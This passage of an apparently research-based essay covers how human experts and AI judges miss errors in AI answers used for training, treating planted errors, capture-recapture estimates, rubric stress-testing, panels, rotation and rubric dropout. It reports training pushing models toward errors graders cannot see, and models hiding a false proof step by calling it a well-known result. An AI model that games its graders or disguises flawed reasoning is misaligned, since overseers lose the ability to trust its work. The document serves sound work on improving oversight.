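In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out the main claims of machine-learning papers and, without a list of error types, alter the text so that a claim no longer held. Each model then searched for its own errors, and the researchers discarded those it found or judged too easy. 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's remained. Human annotators checked a sample of 58 and accepted 57 as genuine. On the final set of 713 altered papers, the best of five models, GPT-5, found the error 39% of the time when it could name ten suspicious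 passages, and 9% when it could name only one.

These figures are lower than those in the other two benchmarks partly because the researchers had removed the easy errors. Detection rates for planted errors always depend on how hard the researchers made the errors to find. A developer can still use the rates to compare two graders on the same errors, but they are unreliable for estimating how many real errors remain.

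### Estimating how many errors nobody found

Having two experts search the same answers independently can help estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose the first expert finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second expert found half of the first expert's errors. If they also found half of all the errors, there are 60 in total. Together the two experts found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, so about 10 remain unseen. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

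The calculation assumes that the errors one expert finds are no easier for the other to find than the rest. But suppose there are 100 errors, 50 easy and 50 hard. The first expert finds 72% of the easy ones and 8% of the hard ones, and the second finds 54% and 6%. They will again find 40 and 30 errors, with about 20 in common, so the estimate will again be about 60. But about 50 errors now remain unseen, five times as many as the calculation suggests, and no one could tell this from the three counts.

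With AI graders, the estimate can fail completely. When Litvak ran the general-purpose models on the papers again, repeated runs of the same model uncovered no further errors. If a second run finds only errors that the first run also found, the formula gives a total equal to the first run's count, implying that no errors remain. For the best system, that total would be 71, although Litvak had planted 100 errors.

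Estimating the total separately for each kind of error removes some of the bias. In the example with 100 errors, this gives the correct total of 50 for the easy ones. For the hard ones, one expert finds four errors and the other finds three, usually with none in common, so the formula gives no estimate. The lack of overlap is still a sign that many more may exist.

The other estimate uses planted errors. Suppose graders find 8 of 20 planted errors, or 40%, and 12 natural errors (ones the model made itself). If they find natural errors at the same rate, there are 12 / 0.40 = 30 natural errors, and 18 remain unseen. With only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%, which would mean 20 to 55 natural errors.

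A larger sample would not help if the planted errors are easier to find than the natural ones. If graders find 40% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural ones, the 12 natural errors they found imply a total of 60, twice the estimate. Shared blind spots also make the estimate too low, because errors that the planters never think of and the graders never notice appear in neither count. Planted errors that are harder than natural ones have the opposite effect, so a set filtered like the one in *FLAWS* could make the estimate much too high. Unless the planters have deliberately removed the easy errors, it is safest to treat both estimates as minimums.

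Litvak suggests using detection rates to estimate how common each kind of error is. If AI reviewers catch only 10% of one kind, there are presumably ten times as many errors of that kind as they report. Litvak notes that this doesn't work for kinds they never catch.

### Rare errors and false threats

Planted errors may also keep graders alert, because people are more likely to miss things that are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search for a target that appeared in either 50% or 1% of trials. People missed 30% of the targets when they were rare, up from 7% when they were common.

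Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Searchers wanted more evidence before reporting a rare target, but they were not reliably worse at telling targets from other things. The shift was large, about 1.8 standard deviations, though small studies with extreme results may have inflated it. Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices.

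The effect may not carry over to grading, because reading an argument is different from searching an image. If it does carry over, graders will miss a growing share of errors as the model improves, even if the errors are no harder to find. It would also distort the before-and-after measurement of false acceptance, because graders would catch a larger share of errors in a test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers than in ordinary work, where perhaps one answer in ten is wrong. A developer can check for this by giving one group of graders an even mix and another group a realistic one.

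Airports have an extreme version of the problem, because real bombs and guns hardly ever appear in passengers' bags. Many airports therefore project stored X-ray images of weapons onto the scans of 1–4% of bags. A screener who raises an alarm learns immediately whether the weapon was one of these images, and then inspects the bag again without it. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million of these images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who detected more of them were also better at catching testers who tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that planted targets can measure how well screeners find real ones.

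However, measuring one person's skill takes many planted targets. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 false threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. That is enough for a first impression, but for decisions that affect the individual, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. By the formula they used, 0.9 would take nearly 400 false threats per screener. If 3% of answers contained planted errors, an expert would have to grade more than 3,000 answers to see 100 of those errors. Developers can plant errors more often than airports do, or pool the results of all graders and measure how well the group catches each kind of error.

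False threats inserted into X-ray images don't always look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 professional screeners rate 600 images containing false threats. The ratings indicated that 34% of such images had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to look for these signs instead of weapons. Graders could likewise learn to notice when the sentence containing a planted error doesn't match the style of the answer around it. One precaution is to plant the error, have a model rewrite the whole answer, and then confirm that the error is still there.

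Seeing planted targets can help people find real ones, but perhaps only those of the same kind. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for rare letters among similar shapes and added extra trials that always contained a target. In their second experiment, the students searched for T and O. When all the extra trials contained the same letter, the students got better at finding that letter in the ordinary trials but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested why. The students did not look at more shapes than before, but they looked first at those that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the extra trials. A developer who plants only wrong doses may therefore make graders better at finding wrong doses without helping them notice missing warnings.

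Other evidence on the benefit is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but they also increased false alarms. The experiments by Becker and colleagues did not show that increase. In mammography, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection over having two readers screen each case. Planting errors is therefore better established as a way to measure graders than to improve them.

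Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when searchers received feedback after every trial, probably because nearly all of it confirmed that nothing was there. A developer who wants to keep graders alert should tell them when they miss a planted error, but has little reason to tell them about every correct approval.

### Attacking a rubric before training

Developers can test a rubric the way they test a human grader, by trying to write bad answers that it fails to penalize. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RubricArmor, that automates this test and repairs the rubric before any model trains on it.

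An AI attacker writes an answer meant to earn full marks under the current rubric despite a serious defect. If an AI grader gives it full marks and a separate AI judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model rates the rest of the rubric as still sound. The process runs for at most seven rounds and ends early after three consecutive rounds without a change. In one example, an answer correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia. It earned full marks because the rubric's only criterion was the city's name. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their medical rubrics gave little weight to false statements, which is the kind of gap such attacks can expose.

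Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Averaged over nine sets of questions, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question and 74.0% for the best rival method. The method worked well only when the attacker wrote out a complete bad answer. When the attacker only described possible defects, the result was 71.7%, and when it wrote answers without deliberate defects, 72.8%. In one set of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, so the gain came from better criteria.

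The repaired rubrics also helped in training. Yang and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 real user requests and got the best result with RubricArmor on 13 of 15 measures. On a benchmark that corrects for answer length, one of the models beat a reference model 28.9% of the time before training, 30.2% after training with the directly written rubrics and 33.6% after training with the repaired ones. The researchers did not measure how many wrong answers passed after training, so we don't know how much of the gap closed. AI models wrote the attacks, confirmed the defects and judged the trained models' answers, so a defect that none of these models can detect would survive every round.

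### Whether planted errors match the ones training produces

The same worry applies to humans who plant errors. They usually have the same education as the graders, so they may have the same blind spots, and the errors they invent may differ from the errors that survive training. Litvak acknowledges that the errors planted in that study may not match the ones in real papers, and Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge the same about theirs.

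The first half of this objection is weaker than it sounds, because thinking of an error is much easier than noticing one. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial missed about 70% of the major errors that researchers had planted, though many of those reviewers would presumably have recognized biased randomization if someone had pointed to it. Planting can reveal any blind spot that comes from where experts direct their attention, as long as one planter thinks of looking there, but it can't reveal errors that nobody in the field would recognize.

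The four-kind example shows how much this limitation could matter. Suppose planted errors lead to repairs that cut the expert's pass rate from 40% to 20% for specialist errors and from 60% to 40% for slow-to-check errors. The planters don't think of the errors in shared blind spots, so the expert still passes 95% of those. The last column assumes that the planters find a way to reveal these errors and that a further repair cuts their pass rate to 50%.

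| After one round of training | No repair | Specialist and slow errors repaired | Shared blind spots repaired too |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 52.8% | 45.2% | 27.9% |
| Gap closed | – | 14% | 47% |
| Wrong answers approved per 1,000 | 97 | 65 | 35 |

With the first set of repairs, a third fewer wrong answers reach users. But these repairs don't address errors in shared blind spots, so they give up most of the possible reduction in the false acceptance rate, even though such errors made up only 5% of the original model's wrong answers. With further rounds of training, the rate would still climb toward 95%, whereas with all three repairs it could not rise above 50%.

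To find these errors, a developer can train a copy of the model against the current graders and collect the answers that the graders approved but the reference check marked wrong. Experts then work out what is wrong with each answer and plant errors of the same kinds in new ones. Nobody has to imagine the errors in advance, and the graders practice on the kinds of mistakes that training reinforces. The training run has to be long enough for the model to start making errors that the graders miss.

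This reply to the objection also has limits. It can't supply errors that the reference check also misses. And once the developer has repaired the grading, a model trained against it may settle on different errors, so the developer has to repeat the search. It's unclear how much of the gap this would close, because researchers, or models instructed to do so, wrote the planted errors in the *BMJ* trial and the three AI benchmarks, and RubricArmor's attacks were also written on instruction.

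Even a small collection of errors from a trained model is useful for checking the planted ones. The developer can mix both into the same grading session and compare detection rates. If graders catch 60% of the planted errors but only 20% of the model's, the planted errors are too easy, and an estimate of total errors based on them will be a third of the true number.

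## Using several experts and rotating them

A developer who knows which errors one expert misses can look for another expert who catches them. Having three experts grade every answer costs three times as much as having one, and is worth it only if the experts miss different errors.

### Choosing the members

Experts can differ in specialty, training and how they check an answer. Specialty matters most when an answer draws on several fields. If a medical answer recommends a drug because of a clinical trial, a physician can judge whether the drug suits the patient, but a pharmacist is more likely to catch a dangerous interaction, and a statistician is more likely to notice that the trial doesn't support the claim. For *QEDBENCH*, a benchmark of university-level proofs written by AI models, Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) gave each of their 48 experts only problems from fields the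 expert had published in.

Experts who trained in the same place may have learned to ignore the same irregularities, as the fingerprint analysts learned to ignore thickened ridges. The method of checking is the easiest thing to vary, because the developer can assign it. For example, one mathematician can read a proof the way a journal referee does, another can work through every line of a randomly chosen section, and a third can test the claim on small cases.

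Planted errors can help in choosing which experts to combine. Suppose expert A finds 80% of wrong doses and 20% of missing warnings, B finds 75% and 25%, and C finds 40% and 50%. C has the worst average if both kinds of error are equally common. But if the experts' misses are independent within each kind, A and B together find 95% of the wrong doses and only 40% of the missing warnings, while A and C find 88% and 60%. C is the better partner for A, especially since training will favor whichever kind of error the pair catches less often.

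### Keeping the verdicts independent

Each expert should record a verdict, a reason and the location of any error before seeing the others' verdicts. An expert who knows that a respected colleague has already approved an answer will probably read it less closely, much as referees do with papers by well-known authors. Paying graders for agreeing with the panel is also risky, because it rewards them for guessing the common verdict and keeping quiet about errors only they have noticed.

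Experts need to agree on what counts as a serious error. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had five experts with experience in mathematics competitions grade 435 AI proofs. The experts first had a practice phase to align their standards and settle difficult cases. They then used a marking scheme for each problem, which an AI model had drafted from known solutions. The experts judged about 85% of these schemes to be reasonable and high-quality.

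This kind of preparation removes disagreements such as how many points to deduct for a small gap. It can also create shared blind spots, because a faulty marking scheme may mislead everyone who uses it. A sensible compromise is to agree on how serious each kind of error is but let the experts decide where to look, apart from any checking method the developer has assigned them.

### Combining the verdicts

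Under majority rule, an answer passes if more than half of the experts approve it. Under a veto rule, a single objection is enough to reject it. With adjudication, another expert decides cases where the panel disagrees.

Suppose each of three experts misses 40% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers. In the first case, their misses are independent. In the second, all three miss the same 20% of errors, and each independently misses a quarter of the rest, so each expert still misses 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 40%. The wrong rejections are independent in both cases.

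| Rule | Wrong answers passed, independent misses | Wrong answers passed, a fifth missed by all | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 35% | 33% | 3% |
| Veto by any of three | 6% | 21% | 27% |
| Veto, with each objection adjudicated | 16% | 29% | 5% |

Majority rule barely reduces the false acceptance rate, even when experts' misses are independent. A majority of nine independent experts would still pass 27% of the wrong answers, while two experts who can each veto an answer would pass 16%. Majority rule mainly helps by rejecting fewer correct answers. It makes things worse for the kinds of error that most experts miss. If each expert independently passes 60% of such errors, a majority of three passes 65%, and if each passes 95%, the majority passes 99%.

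The veto is far better at stopping wrong answers, but if all the experts miss the same fifth of errors, it will still accept at least 20% of wrong answers, however many experts there are. It also rejects 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of correct answers. Training can tolerate some of these rejections if they are fairly random, but if the experts keep rejecting one unfamiliar but valid method, the model will learn to avoid it.

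In the last row of the table, an adjudicator reads every objection, confirms 90% of the justified ones and dismisses 80% of the unjustified ones. These rates are hypothetical, but an adjudicator who knows where the alleged error is should do better than someone who has to find it. Adjudication keeps most of the veto's benefit when misses are independent, and it rejects fewer correct answers than a single expert does.

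In Gonzalez and colleagues' form of adjudication, two experts graded each problem independently where possible, and a third settled their disagreements. If the third expert simply casts a deciding vote, this gives the same result as a majority of three but takes less expert time, because the third expert reads only the answers on which the first two disagree. Ma and colleagues had their graders settle disagreements by discussion instead. In both arrangements, nobody rechecks an answer that every grader has passed, so errors in the graders' shared blind spots go uncaught. A developer should therefore send a random sample of those answers to the reference check.

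### How many votes a panel is worth

Averaging the verdicts of *n* independent graders divides the variance of the result by *n*. If their errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance is 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ* times larger than that. The panel is then as informative as a smaller number of independent graders, called the effective number of votes:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

In the example where all three experts miss the same fifth of errors, any two of them both miss 25% of errors (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25²). If their misses were independent, this would be 16% (0.40²). The correlation *ρ* is the difference divided by the variance of one expert's misses, (0.25 − 0.16) / (0.40 × 0.60) = 0.375. The three experts are therefore equivalent to 3 / 1.75, or about 1.7, independent votes. Nine such experts would be equivalent to 2.25, and adding more could never raise the total above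 1/*ρ*, or about 2.7.

To estimate the correlation, a developer has every expert grade the same set of known wrong answers and records which ones each expert passed. The set can consist of planted errors, though these may not resemble the model's own. The calculation should exclude correct answers because it concerns only misses.

The formula for the effective number of votes is best for deciding whether a tenth expert of the same kind is worth paying for. It doesn't predict how many wrong answers will pass. Raising 0.40 to the power 2.25 suggests that nine experts, each with a veto, would pass 13% of wrong answers, but they would pass 20% because they all miss the same fifth.

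### Pooled judgments of doctors

The most thorough tests of pooled judgment come from medicine. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 radiologists who had worked separately. They simulated groups by combining the radiologists' decisions on whether to recall the patient for more tests. On average, a single radiologist recalled 76.2% of patients with cancer and 33.6% of those without.

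The researchers tried majority rule and a quorum rule, which recalls a patient if the share of radiologists in favor reaches a chosen threshold. With one threshold, five radiologists recalled 86.1% of the patients with cancer, with about as many false alarms as a single radiologist. With another, they found as many cancers as a single radiologist but reduced false alarms to 22.6%. The gains leveled off at around nine radiologists. By setting the threshold, someone designing a grading system can make the same choice between catching more errors and rejecting fewer correct answers. Majority rule and the veto are two of the possible settings.

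These gains are substantial, but smaller than independent errors would produce. If every radiologist had missed each cancer independently and with the same probability, a simple majority of five would have recalled 91% of the patients with cancer and only 21% of those without. The gains were probably smaller because some images are difficult for nearly everyone.

*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues, 2018) pooled the judgments of 13 chiropractors, chiropractic radiologists and medical radiologists on 300 X-rays of the lower spine. Majority rule improved overall accuracy, and most of the gain came from increasing the number of readers from one to three. The benefit was less reliable for finding abnormalities than for avoiding false alarms. More than 5% of the simulated groups of three or five found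 no more abnormalities than their average member did, but the improvement was reliable with seven readers.

Pooling can also partly make up for missing expertise. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) combined physicians' and medical students' ranked diagnoses for 1,572 teaching cases. The right diagnosis was among the top three 62.5% of the time for individuals and 85.6% for groups of nine. On cases in a particular specialty, pairs of doctors from other fields reached 77.7%, compared with 66.3% for single specialists in the field, though only 54 specialists took part in this comparison. The doctors were also proposing diagnoses, so one who thought of the right disease could put it on the group's list, whereas an expert who notices an error on a grading panel can be outvoted under majority rule.

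Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, pooled 260 general practitioners' diagnoses of nine written cases and 30 general practitioners' diagnoses of 12 patients played by actors. Choosing the most common diagnosis improved average accuracy. But among doctors working without diagnostic software, it lowered accuracy on one written case and five acted ones, mostly difficult cases in which many doctors made the same mistake. Training a model against a grading panel produces more and more such cases.

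Blanchard and colleagues also found that following the most experienced doctor in each group gave worse results than the average individual. Following the most confident doctor helped only slightly, and only on the written cases. A developer who wants to give some experts more weight should base the weights on how many planted errors of each kind they catch rather than on their rank.

### Mathematicians grading AI proofs

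Mathematicians often disagree about AI proofs, even when grading research-level problems in areas they know. In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), the mathematician who wrote each problem normally grades the models' solutions from 0 to 3. To test reliability, the researchers had several people grade solutions to 43 of the problems, which gave 144 pairs of grades. The two grades were identical in 56.2% of pairs and within one point in 89.6%. Agreement within one point is a loose standard on a four-point scale, since one grader may think the proof complete while the other finds a gap.

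Graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the solution contained faulty logic, which is not far above chance for a yes-or-no question. A developer who rewards only correct final results can therefore expect consistent verdicts, but those verdicts provide little information about the argument behind the result.

Schmitt and colleagues examined the disagreements and found that the second grader sometimes marked a correct solution wrong because they did not know that a result cited by the model existed and applied. They expect the usual graders, who know their own problems better, to make this mistake less often. Under a veto rule, one grader making this mistake is enough to reject a correct proof, which is a good reason to have someone adjudicate the objections. Looking up a cited theorem usually takes much less time than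 regrading the proof.

A grader may also make the opposite and more dangerous mistake of accepting a theorem that doesn't exist. Schmitt and colleagues report that models often hide the one false step in a proof by calling it a well-known result. Different models sometimes take the same false shortcut, so their agreement is weak evidence that the step is sound.

Ma and colleagues found closer agreement on competition problems. More than one expert graded 41% of the proofs, and their grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time on a scale from 0 to 7. The practice phase, marking schemes and known solutions probably helped. Neither study measured how many wrong proofs passed. Graders with exactly the same blind spots would agree perfectly, so high agreement may reflect clear standards or shared mistakes.

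Expert panels are also slow. Gonzalez and colleagues' experts spent more than 1,000 hours on about 1,300 proofs, or roughly 45 minutes per proof. This slowness is the main reason developers turn to panels of AI judges.

### Panels of AI judges

AI judges make many of the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 sentence pairs with the majority opinion of 100 people on each pair. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

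When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem, since the two judges in each of the three most similar pairs came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Kohli tried cleverer ways of combining the votes, some of which used the correct answers to set the weights, but the stable methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

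This figure may not carry over to people. Kohli estimates that small panels of the human annotators would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same questions, although the estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable. The task is also inherently ambiguous, because the majority opinion of 100 people is not always right. Experts in one field may share more mistakes than ordinary annotators do, because their training is similar. Developers need to measure the correlation among their own experts.

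*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same problem in newer models. Judges chose the better of two answers. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, were worth about 3.5 independent votes. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91–93% of the time but were worth only 1.4 independent votes. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

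Mixing strong and weak models produced more varied errors. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel from 1.9 effective votes to 3.8. However, the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority vote of the three leading models. Under majority rule, adding more independent judges helps little if they are much less accurate. A weaker judge that notices different errors may be more useful for raising objections that an adjudicator then checks.

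Average correlation can also be misleading. When Hossain and colleagues made a smaller group of judges fail together, the measured correlation could drop even though the panel's majority decisions became less reliable. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify which judges fail together and to choose the voting rule. On eight outside sets of factual claims, this procedure selected simple majority each time, which only confirmed the default.

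When a panel compares two models, the experts' verdicts on the same answer are not independent observations. In up to 28% of the study's comparisons, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference between two systems, while a test that counted each item once did not. A developer who measures false acceptance before and after training should therefore base the sample size on the number of wrong answers, however many experts grade each one.

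### What training does to a panel

The studies of doctors and mathematicians did not train a model on the pooled verdicts, but the example with four kinds of error shows what might happen if one did. Suppose one panel has three similar experts, each with the pass rates from that example, and their misses are independent within each kind of error. A second, varied panel has one such expert, a specialist who passes only 10% of specialist errors, and an expert with a tool that cuts the pass rate for errors in shared blind spots from 95% to 50%.

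| | One expert | Similar, majority | Similar, veto | Varied, majority | Varied, veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate, original model | 20.3% | 17.2% | 7.4% | 14.9% | 4.7% |
| False acceptance rate after one round of training | 52.8% | 63.8% | 56.7% | 63.0% | 31.9% |
| Gap closed | – | −21% | −7% | −19% | 40% |
| Wrong answers approved per 1,000 after training | 97 | 96 | 52 | 84 | 19 |
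| Correct answers rejected | 10% | 3% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

Majority rule seems to help when tested on the original model, but it makes the false acceptance rate worse after training. It removes nearly all the plain errors, but when three similar experts would each pass an error 95% of the time, the majority passes it 99% of the time. Varying the panel hardly helps, because the two experts without the tool outvote the one who has it.

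Letting any one of three similar experts veto an answer almost halves the number of wrong answers approved, though the remaining errors are mostly ones that the experts can't see. Further rounds of training would push this panel's false acceptance rate toward 86%, compared with a limit of 45% for the varied panel with a veto. The example leaves out correlation within each kind of error, which would make the vetoes less effective. It still suggests that a developer with money for three verdicts should spend it on different kinds of experts and act on a lone objection after checking it.

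### Rotating the experts

Rotation means drawing a different expert from a pool for each question or each stage of training. It need not cost more than using a single expert, since each answer still gets only one verdict.

Rotating experts penalizes some errors less than a panel in which any expert can veto an answer. If the developer draws one of three experts at random, the model's expected reward is the average approval of all three. An error that one expert always misses and the other two always catch still earns a third of the full reward on average, while a veto would give it nothing. This matters most for questions the model can't yet answer correctly. If its other attempts never pass, a wrong answer that passes a third of the time earns the most reward, and training will reinforce it.

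In the four-kind example, rotating the varied panel gives a false acceptance rate of 46% after one round of training. Rotation closes 12% of the gap, compared with 40% for the veto, but uses a third as many expert hours as the veto. Rotating three similar experts closes none of the gap, because they all have the same pass rates.

Rotation does prevent the model from being fitted to one person. If only one expert in a pool of 20 is impressed by a certain phrase, the phrase raises the average reward by about a twentieth of what it would if that expert graded everything. This works only if the model can't tell who will grade its answer, so the developer should keep the grader's identity and any personal instructions out of the prompt. Training a reward model on the mixed verdicts of many experts has a similar averaging effect.

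The same expert should grade all the answers that training compares with one another. Many reinforcement learning methods generate several answers to a question and reward those that score above the group's average. If a strict expert grades half the answers and a lenient expert grades the other half, the model will learn from the difference between the experts as though it were a difference in the quality of the answers.

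Rotation also makes it easier to reserve some experts for testing, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their panel of AI judges. If the false acceptance rate rises for the experts used in training but not for those held back, the model has probably learned the habits of particular people, and a larger pool should help. If the rate rises equally for both groups, the experts more likely share the blind spot, and rotation will not remove it.

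### Dropping criteria at random

The closest evidence on rotation during training comes from *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which kept the same AI grader but changed which rubric criteria counted. At each training step, the method removes a random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria, always leaving at least three, and scores the answers on the rest. It uses the same criteria for all answers to a question, so their scores remain comparable.

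They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on separate benchmarks, and both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much, scored the answers. Without dropout, Sonnet's score for the largest model's medical answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%.

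The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the largest model. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout raised the late scores at every model size, by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science, though one of the 12 comparisons showed no gain. It also reduced the share of criteria that the training grader credited and the stronger judge rejected, from 37.3% to 29.5% for the largest model in science. But it only slowed the decline. With half of the criteria dropped, that model's science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peaks differed much less than the late scores, so dropout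 would help little if the developer keeps the best checkpoint, and is more useful when the developer can't tell when to stop training.

The benefit is limited because, averaged over all the random choices, dropping criteria leaves the relative rewards of different answers unchanged, apart from a scale factor that the training method removes. The model is still trained toward the same target, just as a model graded by rotating experts is trained toward their average approval. Dropout does add noise to the reward, and the noise is greatest for an answer that owes its advantage to a single criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that this makes narrow tricks harder to learn, but they present it as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

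Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, the requirement disappears only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together, which raises that chance to 50%, and it improved the stronger judge's scores further. Experts with the same training are like duplicate criteria, so a developer who rotates experts should sometimes replace the whole group with people from a different background.

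### What auditors lose when they rotate

Financial auditors have long worked under rotation rules. The European Union generally requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change their audit firm after ten years, while American law makes the lead partner on a public company's audit step down after five. The aim is to prevent auditors from becoming too close to the company or too used to its way of doing things.

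However, new auditors don't know the company as well, and this seems to weaken their early audits. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraud in American companies' accounts was more likely during an audit firm's first three years, and found no sign that it became more likely after a long tenure. American companies choose when to change audit firms, and troubled companies may change more often, so inexperience may not be the cause. Italy provides a better test because it has required companies to rotate audit firms since 1975. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that the quality of reported earnings there was lower in the first three years after a change than later.

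Replacing the lead auditor but keeping the same firm may work better. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) studied Chinese companies whose lead audit partner had to change. Auditors made more corrections to the accounts in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The new partner may have noticed things the old one had stopped seeing, and the old partner may have been more careful because a successor would soon see the work.

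Expert graders also gain useful knowledge from experience, and some of it is lost when they are rotated out. Someone who has read hundreds of a model's answers knows where hidden gaps tend to be, and a newcomer has to learn this from scratch. A developer can limit the loss by replacing one grader at a time and giving each newcomer a list of the errors that earlier graders found. The newcomer should get the list only after grading a first batch of answers, so that the developer can see what a fresh reader notices without it.

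## Giving experts more time and tools

A developer can give each expert more time and better tools for checking answers instead of hiring more experts. Whether this helps depends on why the expert missed the error. More time would probably help journal referees, who skip parts of a proof because they have only a day or so to read it. But Wen and colleagues' programming graders ran their own tests and still passed more wrong programs after the model was trained.

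### What extra time can find

With more time, experts would find some errors they can recognize but haven't reached, such as a wrong sign on page 30 of a calculation. They would still miss errors they don't know enough to recognize. A physician who has never heard of an interaction between two drugs won't discover it by rereading the recommendation.

Suppose a share *u* of wrong answers contain errors that the expert would never recognize. Of the other wrong answers, the share that the expert has not yet caught halves every *h* hours. After *t* hours, the false acceptance rate is

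*u* + (1 − *u*) × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

If *u* is 20% and *h* is one hour, the rate is 60% after one hour, 40% after two, 25% after four and 20% after eight. The second hour lowers the rate by 20 points, but the last four hours lower it by only five, and more time never brings it below 20%.

A developer can estimate *u* by planting errors in the work the experts grade. After the experts finish grading, the developer points to each passage where they missed an error and asks whether it is correct. If they now see the error, more time would probably have helped. If they defend the passage, they lack some knowledge, and the developer should find a tool or another specialist to supply it. The developer should also ask about some correct passages, or the experts will learn that every passage in question is wrong.

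### What each tool makes visible

With search, an expert can open a cited source and check whether it contains the claimed result. The expert can also look up definitions and facts from outside their field, which helps with some errors that extra time alone would never reveal.

**Running code** lets experts test a claim on particular cases. A mathematician can try an inequality on thousands of random numbers, and a statistician can recompute a result from the data. A single counterexample refutes a general claim, however persuasive the argument for it. But a claim that passes every test may still fail in a case that nobody tried.

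An **AI critic** is a model that reads the answer and flags suspected faults. It can direct the expert to parts of the answer they would otherwise have skipped.

**Restating a proof in small blocks** shows the assumptions behind each step. In a long proof, the author may prove a lemma under one condition and use it 20 pages later where the condition doesn't hold. This mistake is easier to notice if each block lists its assumptions and conclusions.

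### First Proof's informal round

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, shows what careful human checking of AI work involves. In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten problems from their own research and briefly kept their solutions encrypted. Anyone could try the problems with AI. The organizers did not grade the answers, but mathematicians discussed them on a message board.

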